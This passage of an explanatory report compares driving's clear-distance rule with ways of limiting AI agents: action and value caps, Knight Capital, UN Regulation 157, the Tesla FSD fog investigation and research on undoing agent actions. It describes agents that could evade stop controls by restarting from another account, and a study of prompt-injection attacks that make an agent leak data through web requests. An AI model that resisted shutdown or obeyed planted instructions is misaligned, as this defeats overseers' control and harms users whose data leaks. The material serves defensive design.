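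The reply is sound, but it gives up part of the original claim. If severity and authorisation can each block an action, being able to undo it is no longer enough for the agent to act alone. The omelette example shows that reversibility isn't always necessary either. A message confirming that a customer's request has arrived can't be undone, but it is almost always harmless. A company could reasonably let its agent send thousands of these without approval, yet require a person to confirm the archiving of 300 active accounts, even though a single command can reverse it.

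## The view that an AI agent's actions should be limited in number and value

The pharmacy's agent archived 300 active accounts before anyone checked its work. If the pharmacy had made it stop for a check after every 20 accounts, at most 20 customers would have been unable to order medicine. That limit would have worked even if nobody had considered whether archiving was reversible or how much harm it could do.

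Supporters of caps want to limit the number and value of an agent's actions, whatever kind they are. Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them works only if people classify every tool correctly. A cap limits the damage when they misclassify one.

Caps also address the speed at which agents act. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, warns that agents make decisions too fast for oversight to reliably catch unauthorised actions before they do harm. A clerk who misreads the refund policy might issue 30 wrong refunds by lunchtime, but an agent could issue thousands in the same time.

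IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) includes versions of five common limits. The table applies them to the agent that tidies a database of 10,000 customers, assuming it can also issue refunds.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | A person approves any refund above $500 | Hundreds of wrong refunds of $499 |
| Rate limit | The agent archives at most 20 records an hour | One very harmful action |
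| Narrow permissions | The agent can edit phone numbers but not bank details | Wrong phone numbers |
| Staged release | The agent handles 100 customers for a week before it gets the rest | Errors too rare to appear among 100 customers |
| Stop control | An employee can cut off the agent's access at once | Harm before anyone uses the control |

A company therefore needs several of these limits together, and software outside the model to enforce them. IMDA advises organisations to block a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction.

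### How fast an agent may act

The clear-distance rule limits a driver's speed based on the road available for stopping. A company could similarly limit an agent's speed based on how much the company can tolerate losing before someone stops the agent. The formula below illustrates the idea and does not come from any law or standard.

Suppose an agent acts *r* times a second and begins to make the same mistake every time. If it takes *T* seconds to detect the problem and halt the agent, the agent makes *rT* mistakes. Each costs *L*, and the company can recover a share *q* of the money, so its lasting loss is *rTL*(1 − *q*). To keep this within a tolerable loss *B*, the company needs

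*r* ≤ *B* / (*T* × *L* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose an agent issues refunds of $50, and the company can recover 80% of the money but needs 12 minutes to notice and halt a run of mistakes. If the company can tolerate a loss of $1,000, the agent may issue at most one refund every 7.2 seconds. In 12 minutes it could issue 100 wrong refunds, so the company would pay out $5,000 and get back $4,000.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

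| Change to the example | Fastest permitted rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | One action every 7.2 s |
| Detection and halting take 1 minute | One every 0.6 s |
| Detection and halting take 2 hours | One every 72 s |
| Nothing is recoverable | One every 36 s |
| Each mistake costs $500 | One every 72 s |

Faster detection helps an agent more than it helps a car, which still has to brake after its driver reacts. Cutting an agent's *T* by 60% multiplies the permitted rate by 2.5. The benefit may be larger in practice, since a bank can sometimes cancel a payment within minutes but is less likely to recover it a month later.

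Assuming that every action is wrong is reasonable when the agent has misread a policy, since the mistake affects every refund, but it is too pessimistic when errors are scattered. If only one refund in 20 is wrong, the formula allows the agent to work 20 times as fast. But people usually take longer to notice scattered errors, which lowers the permitted rate.

### Where the formula fails

Suppose the agent makes payments of $10,000 and the other figures stay the same. The formula allows one payment every 24 minutes, but a single wrong payment loses $2,000, twice the tolerable amount. Slowing the agent further cannot help, because even the first payment is too large. The company therefore also needs to cap the value of each action, at $5,000 in this example, and require approval for anything larger.

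Counting actions can mislead too, since one command can email every customer. Caps on emails and deletions should be based on the number of recipients and files. Several agents may also share a faulty instruction. If a company runs 20 refund agents and can tolerate a total loss of $1,000, each agent may issue only one refund every 144 seconds.

A harder problem is that the company may not know *T*. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The user confirms each fix, and a reviewer audits a sample of these cases "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, a mistake the user misses could go unnoticed for that long. With *T* at 14 days and the other figures from the refund example, the formula would allow one action every 3.4 hours, too slow to be useful.

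The company can avoid having to estimate *T* by limiting the total between checks:

number of actions between checks ≤ *B* / (*L* × (1 − *q*))

In the refund example, this comes to 100 refunds. The agent may issue them at any speed, but must then wait until somebody has checked them.

This limit depends on the quality of the check. Suppose a reviewer looks at 10 refunds chosen at random from each batch of 100. If the agent has misread the policy, all 10 are wrong and the reviewer should notice at once. If only 5 of the 100 are wrong, the reviewer has a 58% chance of seeing none of them. At that rate, the reviewer would find a wrong refund after 2.4 batches on average, when the agent would have issued about 12 wrong refunds. That is a good result for a fairly light check, provided the reviewer can recognise a wrong refund. The check does not protect against harm that leaves no sign at the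 time, such as a leak of personal data discovered a year later.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

American stockbrokers have had to limit automated orders in this way since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers firms that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers such access.

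The rule requires controls on both single orders and running totals. A firm's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is outside set limits, either individually or over a short period. The firm chooses the thresholds, but it must document its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

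A year after the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

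The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and had not retested the old code. On 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which are bets that a price will fall.

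Knight had some of the limits that supporters of caps recommend, but they did not work together. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

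If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of their combined value. At those rates, an automatic stop that took 10 seconds to work would have left Knight with about $25 million in positions and a loss of about $1.7 million. This estimate is rough, because Knight's own orders moved prices and the account also held positions from other sources. Even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the stop would have prevented most of the loss.

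Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault while the orders continued, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too. A company should therefore be able to stop an agent before anyone understands what has gone wrong, and should treat the repair as a separate job.

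Staged release did not help either. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but customers could not use the new feature until 1 August, so the fault could not appear earlier. Staging catches faults only if each stage uses the new software for real work and someone checks the results. From about 8:01 on 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on the warning.

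Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case shows that limits required by law can still fail, especially when a firm checks its own. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

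Limits on value also suit trading unusually well, because every order has a price and a firm can total its positions within seconds. The firm can also sell unwanted shares, though usually at a loss. A company whose agent sends emails or edits medical records has no such total, so it has to count messages or records and guess how much harm each could do.

### What the law requires

The market access rule is binding, and it should cover AI agents that trade because it applies to a broker's orders however the broker generates them. The European Union's AI Act applies to many more industries but requires a different kind of control. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or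 something similar.

Article 14 does not limit how many actions a system may take or how much it may spend. It does require that stopping the system leave it in a safe state, which is harder than switching it off. An agent halted halfway through merging two customer records could leave both incomplete, so its designers need to make it finish or reverse the merge before it stops.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. For high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products covered by certain other EU safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the sections of the Act containing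 the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that corrects phone numbers or pays a company's suppliers normally would not, even if it could lose far more money.

### What governments advise

Singapore's framework covers ordinary business agents in much more detail, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that it is voluntary. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, so a company that ignores the framework may still be held responsible for the results.

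IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs. It suggests requiring a person's approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as payments above a preset amount. It leaves that amount to the organisation, as the SEC leaves its thresholds to the broker. It also suggests refusing an action by default when the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve. Without this default, a cap could stop applying when supervision fails.

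IMDA advises organisations to prepare ways to take an agent offline. Serious alerts might pause the agent until a person has reviewed them, and a catastrophic malfunction might require shutting it down and switching to a fallback. IMDA also warns that reviewers tire and start approving everything. Organisations can detect this by tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide. A company that adopts the 100-refund limit should watch both figures, because a reviewer who approves each batch in two seconds has in effect removed the limit.

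Two of IMDA's case studies show how such limits work in practice. The data company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin was 5%, the agent could overpay by at most $25,000. The ceiling would not stop it from paying one employee too much and another too little, so Terminal 3 also limits which records the agent can use and caps expense claims.

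GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own staff only, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It fixed problems and built central logging and monitoring before extending access to other agencies and then to contractors. Unlike Knight's staged installation, GovTech's release put the agents to real work on a small scale first.

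American standards work is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme in February 2026 to develop technical standards and guidance for agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the programme focuses on security, identity and how agents work with other systems. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST has also released a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions. Neither sets a cap on spending or the number of actions, but caps depend on identifying agents reliably. If an agent can act through three accounts that nobody has linked to it, a limit of 20 deletions an hour on each account allows it 60 an hour.

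### Models that accept being stopped

A stop control is less reliable if the agent works around it, for example by restarting itself from another account. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document about keeping people in control of advanced AI. That aim would be hard to meet with a model that resisted being shut down.

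Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a company policy that applies only to Microsoft's own products. Microsoft released it for public consultation and intends it to guide the development of its models from 2027.

A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but someone still has to notice the problem and know how to stop it. Nothing in Knight's software prevented its engineers from shutting it down, yet it kept trading for 45 minutes. A company also needs a control that works even if the model doesn't accept shutdown, such as cancelling the agent's credentials and clearing its queued jobs. Regular drills would let the company measure how long this takes, which is the halting part of *T*. It would still have to estimate the time needed to notice a mistake.

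## Can a system tell how far it can see?

A company can time a shutdown by holding a drill, but measuring what a car or an agent has failed to notice is harder, and every version of the limit depends on it. The clear-distance formula gives a safe speed only if the estimate of the visible range is right, and that range changes with the weather, the light and the state of the sensors. If a car's software estimates 100 metres when the true range is 40, the car may drive at 108 km/h where the formula allows 62.

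### How a car estimates its range

A sensor can detect large objects from further away than small ones, so it has no single range. Suppose a camera has 30 pixels for each degree of its view, and its software needs an object to span 10 pixels to recognise it reliably. It would recognise the back of a car, 1.8 metres wide, at about 310 metres, a child 25 centimetres wide at 43 metres, and a 10-centimetre piece of debris at only 17 metres. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², the car could travel at 65 km/h and still stop for the child, but at only 35 km/h to stop for the debris. A designer therefore has to decide which object the range refers to before the car can estimate it.

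Fog shortens all these ranges by reducing contrast. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which the contrast between a dark object and its background falls to 5% of its clear-air value. In even fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, so a camera that needs 20% of normal contrast has a range of

range = visibility × ln(0.2)/ln(0.05) ≈ 0.54 × visibility

When the weather report gives visibility as 100 metres, this camera sees about 54 metres. The formula then allows 75 km/h, rather than the 108 km/h it would allow for 100 metres.

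Dirt on a lens is fairly easy for software to spot, because it stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves. Glare can appear within a second as the road bends, but it leaves an obvious bright patch. Thin fog is probably the hardest of the three to spot, because the image still looks like a road, only paler.

A car can check its sensor range against mapped objects. If a road sign should come into view at 120 metres and the camera first recognises it at 60, the range has roughly halved, at least for signs. A second type of sensor also helps, because radar may still detect a vehicle that the camera has lost in glare. The same evidence can show that the car has left its operational design domain, for instance because rain has turned to snow, but this doesn't provide the distance in metres that the clear-distance formula requires.

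### "Nothing detected" and "seen to be clear"

An empty image can mean that the road is empty or that the camera cannot see what is on it. Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 has an obstacle, and the car's software detects 99.9% of obstacles in clear air but only 40% in fog. If it detects nothing in clear air, the chance that an obstacle is there anyway is about 1 in 10 million. In fog, the chance is about 1 in 17,000, 600 times as high, although the software's output is the same.

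The software therefore needs a third category. It can mark each patch of road as occupied, clear or unknown, and call a patch clear only when it has positive evidence. A laser pulse that bounces back from the road surface 50 metres ahead is good evidence, because nothing blocked its path. Recognising the lane markings at that distance is weaker evidence, since an object could be lying between them. The visible range is then the distance to the first unknown patch in the car's path.

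### How UN Regulation 157 ties speed to range

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) includes this link between range and speed in its approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the vehicle at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The manufacturer declares a forward detection range, testers check it, and the declared range limits the system's speed.

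The first two columns below come from the regulation, which assumes braking at 5 m/s². The other two follow from that assumption.

| Maximum speed | Minimum forward range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left for reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

At motorway speeds, this is the clear-distance formula with a reaction time of about half a second.

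When a vehicle cannot achieve this range or braking, for example on a slippery road, the regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to the actual range and braking, so that it can always stop before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. With a half-second reaction, a system whose range falls from 90 metres to 40 in fog would have to slow from 100 km/h to about 64. If the road were also slippery and the car could brake at only 3 m/s², the limit would be about 51 km/h.

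Slowing down takes distance too. If the range drops to 40 metres just as the car enters a fog bank at 100 km/h, the car covers about 60 metres before it slows to 64 km/h, and over that distance it is going too fast for what it can see. To avoid this, the system has to recognise the fog bank from outside and treat the road inside as unknown.

The system must also ask the driver to take over when it detects weather it cannot handle. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to do so. At a steady 100 km/h, the car would cover 278 metres in that time, three times its required range. A handover therefore cannot replace slowing down, and the regulation allows the system to reduce speed while it waits.

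Some of the requirements address the problem of the empty image. The system has to keep checking its own performance, for example by confirming after the vehicle starts that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range. For lane changes, if the system detects nothing approaching from behind, it must assume that a vehicle is at the edge of the system's current rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

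On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car doing 100 km/h would need to see about 81 metres behind it to change lanes. That distance gives a vehicle assumed to be approaching from behind room to start braking at 3 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and still stay the required distance back. If mud on the rear sensor cuts its range to 60 metres, the car has to stay in its lane, even if the next lane looks empty.

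The regulation is more lenient about obstacles hidden by the vehicle ahead. At 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is 26.7 metres. If the vehicle ahead drives over debris, a follower at that distance with a half-second reaction time would have to brake at about 7.6 m/s² to stop before reaching it, which is possible on a dry road but probably not on a wet one. For a "suddenly appearing obstacle", the regulation requires the system to minimise the risk and acknowledges that the system may not always avoid a collision.

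The range estimate is the weak point. Manufacturers have to describe how their systems detect and compensate for poor visibility, and approval bodies assess the description, but the sensing requirements set no maximum error for the range a system calculates as it drives.

### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and developed software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded.

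In November 2023, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, as Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA first described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It had also redefined the defect as the system's failure to detect that its view was degraded and to warn the driver.

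In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert at the last moment is almost useless. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 101 metres to stop. To avoid a stationary vehicle by braking, that driver would need the alert while still at least 3.6 seconds away.

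Tesla judged that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, and so would probably not have changed the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes among millions of cars cannot give a failure rate without figures for how far the cars drove in fog and glare, but they do show that the degradation software can miss common driving conditions.

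On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA is concerned about the updated software as well as the original. If it finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

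In July, the regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for much of the information that a clear-distance limit would need. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view has degraded, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

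Tesla's public statements are much more confident. The letter quotes posts in which the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which vehicles had the update. TTNews reported that Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgraded investigation.

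Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Supervision is a good safeguard if the driver can tell when the cameras can't see the road. But low sun can dazzle a camera while the driver, with the visor down, still sees the car in front and has no reason to think that FSD doesn't. NHTSA suggests in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

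More sensitive software would give more false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and the software flags 95% of those minutes but also 2% of the clear ones. About two-thirds of its alerts would then be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for these error counts and asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

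This is a reason to adjust speed as well as send alerts. Slowing by 10 km/h after a false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds, and the car can do it without waiting for the driver. Tesla may be moving in this direction. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the version reaching early users in November 2026 should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather. It is unclear whether it calculates those speeds from an estimate of visible range.

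Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA appears not to have closed the investigation or secured a recall by early December.

### What a software agent cannot see

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a range estimate is a record of what it has read, when it read it, and what it could not open.

The age of an agent's data is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose each of a company's 10,000 customer records changes once every 100 days on average. If an agent copies the database and writes its corrections back a day later, about 100 records will have changed, and the agent may overwrite the newer values. After a week, nearly 700 will have changed. Software has an advantage over driving here because the agent does not need to know which records are out of date. The database can reject any change to a record that someone else has edited since the agent read it.

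An agent can also be wrong about which system it is in. Companies often test software on a copy of their live database, and a good copy looks almost the same as the original. Suppose an agent is 95% sure it is working in the copy. Finding the expected customer tables should not make it more confident, because it would find the same tables in the live database. Only something that differs between the two can help, such as the account name the server returns. A 5% chance of error is far too high for an agent about to delete a table. It is safer to give the agent credentials that do not work on the live system, so that it cannot delete the live table if it is wrong.

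Agents can lose track of facts they already have, much as FSD lost track of vehicles ahead. DeepSeek R1 did this in Chang and Geng's airport example. A log of everything an agent has read can therefore include facts the agent is not taking into account.

An empty search result can be as ambiguous as an empty image. An agent that looks for unpaid invoices and finds none may have searched every folder, but it may also have lacked permission to open the finance folder, or the search may have timed out halfway. If the tool returns the same empty list each time, the agent cannot tell these cases apart. The tool can fix this by also reporting its coverage, for example that it searched 40 of 52 folders and could not open the other 12.

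A company can test an agent's coverage by planting a known record where its search should find it. This is similar to the start-up check in Regulation 157. If the search misses the record, it covers less than the agent's designers assumed.

Effects outside the agent's logs are harder to assess, because no search covers them. Suppose an agent wants to delete 10,000 shared files, checks 100 of them at random for links from other documents, and finds none. At 95% confidence, up to about 300 of the files (3%) could still have such links. This estimate covers only links the agent can find. If a spreadsheet on a colleague's laptop links to one of the files, the agent would miss it even after checking all 10,000, and the log would still record 10,000 successful deletions and no errors.

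The UN's rule for lane changes suggests handling this by assuming that something is waiting just beyond the edge of the view. If the agent last synchronised a file six hours ago, it would assume that somebody has edited it since. But as with hidden pedestrians, such assumptions have no natural limit, and an agent that assumed the worst about everything it cannot inspect would hardly do anything without asking.

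It would be better for the agent to know which gaps matter. OpenAI's rule about asking when unsure depends on this ability, and researchers can measure whether models have it.

### Measuring whether a system knows its limits

For a car, the decisive test would compare the system's estimate of how far it can see with how far it actually can. Engineers could place a child-sized dummy and some dark debris on a test road, then drive towards them in fog, in low sun and with dirty lenses. On each approach, they would record the system's estimate and the distance at which it recognised the object.

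Overestimates are the dangerous errors, even when they are not large. Suppose the system estimates its range at 60 metres when the true range is 45. With a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², the formula would allow a speed of 80 km/h. The car would still be going at about 50 km/h when it hit an object first detected at 45 metres.

About 300 approaches without a dangerous overestimate would show, with 95% confidence, that such errors happen less than 1% of the time in the conditions tested. Showing that they happen less than once in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 approaches without one. A manufacturer could collect that many on public roads by fitting some cars with a second type of sensor and checking the cameras against it. The detection distances that NHTSA has requested would not be enough for this comparison, because they do not include the system's estimates at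 the time.

Researchers could give an agent the same task twice, once with everything it needs and once with something missing or misleading. They might swap in a week-old copy of the data, hide a folder, or label the live database as a test copy. They would then record whether the agent noticed the problem and whether it asked about it, or at least acted on a smaller scale.

Researchers need to test the complete version of each task too, because an agent that always asks would appear to notice every gap if tested only on incomplete tasks. An agent that pauses on 90% of the incomplete tasks and 10% of the complete ones can tell the difference fairly well. One that pauses on 95% and 90% misses fewer gaps, but a supervisor learns almost nothing from its pauses. Researchers should also record how much the agent did before it paused, since it is too late to ask about a missing folder after deleting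 5,000 files.

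## Does undoing an action restore what was there?

An agent that notices a missing folder only after deleting 5,000 files can still try to get them back. Whether that works matters for the comparison with driving, because a car that stops short of a pedestrian has ended the danger it posed, while reversing an agent's action may leave some of the harm in place and can cause new harm.

### Five classes for 536 tools

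In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested what agents can undo. The customer-database example followed their default policy. They sort tool calls into five classes and keep a draft registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | 333 |
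| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

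Of the 203 tools that change anything, the registry counts only 31 as restorable and more than half as irreversible.

Exact restoration (R1) depends on the same three conditions as the phone-number corrections in the customer database: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

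Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, where Sufi kept the registry's rating for one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to a higher class. This is a problem for the view that an agent may act alone when it can undo the action, because restorable tools are the only ones the policy lets an agent use to change something without prior approval.

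The review does not measure how often the registry is wrong. Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings. Many disagreements arose from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change or who could reverse it. Two careful designers could therefore put the same tool in different classes, so one company's agent would act alone where another's would ask first.

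MCP has its own labels for tools, such as read-only and destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into the five classes and got a different class from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether the agent had to ask.

### Catching leaks in recorded attacks

Some irreversible actions look like harmless reading. An agent that has read a private message might open a web page whose address contains part of that message, which reveals the text to whoever runs the page. Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" addresses such leaks. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

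Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, from two benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47, and in 29 of those they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have held that action for approval in all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval for any call that writes data would have held it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

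All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi counted those requests as ordinary reads, the total fell back to 18. The result is good evidence for monitoring web requests, but we can't conclude much from it about whether sorting actions by reversibility is useful in general. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

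A further test simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added to it, so that the change could be undone. On these benchmarks, this removed only one of the 1,904 approvals, because the harmless runs contained only one change that qualified.

### Undoing an edit after a colleague has made another

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery experiments. In one, a program edited a text file, and in some versions a second person edited it afterward. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the program's edit. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file.

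| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Merge the versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Original is back | Original is back | Original is back |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | No undo, colleague's work survives | Agent's edit goes, colleague's work survives |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | No undo, colleague's work survives | No undo, colleague's work survives |

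The same thing happened in SQLite, a widely used database program. If an agent creates a table by mistake, deleting it puts the database back as it was, but if a colleague has added a row to it in the meantime, that row is destroyed too. The database then matches its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would report a perfect recovery.

Restoring an old copy erases more updates the longer a mistake goes undetected. In the earlier example of 10,000 customer records, restoring a day-old copy of the whole database would overwrite about 100 records that had changed since. If a complaint revealed the mistake only after three weeks, restoring the copy from before the mistake would overwrite about 1,900.

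A selective undo reverses only the agent's changes and skips any record that someone has edited since. In SQLite, this worked when Waghmare and Sufi had saved the old values. SQLite's own rollback command didn't help, because the tool had already made the change permanent by the time it returned. A selective undo also leaves the skipped records for a person to sort out. If the agent had wrongly changed 1,000 records three weeks earlier, there would be about 190 of them.

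In Git, which programmers use to track versions of a project, stepping back one version normally undoes the agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes). But if a colleague has since made another commit, the same command removes the colleague's commit from the current version history and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on disk. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two versions, undoing it restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way.

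Even closing a browser tab is only sometimes reversible. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a rich-text editor, the unsaved text was lost in all three browsers. An agent would need to know which browser and editor it was using before it could treat closing a tab as reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular recovery claims, so the results do not measure how often undoing fails in ordinary use. The edits also came one after another, and the test set-up, not the classifier, supplied the recovery methods. They conclude that their evidence does not establish that the registry is accurate throughout, that recovery is generally reliable or that their system reduces harm in practice. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.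 Kang and colleagues likewise describe POLAR's undo sequences as hypotheses, not as proof that recovery will succeed.

### How little research there is on rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It labels 435 works by which of ten operations each dealt with. Retrieving stored information was the most common, with 269 works, and rollback was the least common, with 27. None of the 435 reported how often agents recovered after their stored information was corrupted, or what recovery cost.

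They started from 97 works, followed citations in both directions and ran fifteen rounds of searches. Many of the searches targeted rollback, deletion and permissions, so the shortage probably doesn't come from looking in the wrong place. The exact figure is less certain. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as covering rollback. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be less than a third of the figure for retrieval.

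The 27 works also cover three different abilities: correcting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think work on reversing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests. An agent needs this third ability most if undoing is to replace braking.

Recovery can also cause new mistakes. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes, and the company restores it from a copy saved just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of paying, so it may pay again. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues describe keeping a separate record of outside effects, which the restored agent consults instead of repeating the request.

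*UndoBench* reports a recovery success rate of slightly under half, but a benchmark doesn't include colleagues adding rows or customers waiting for their bookings.

### Three deleted databases

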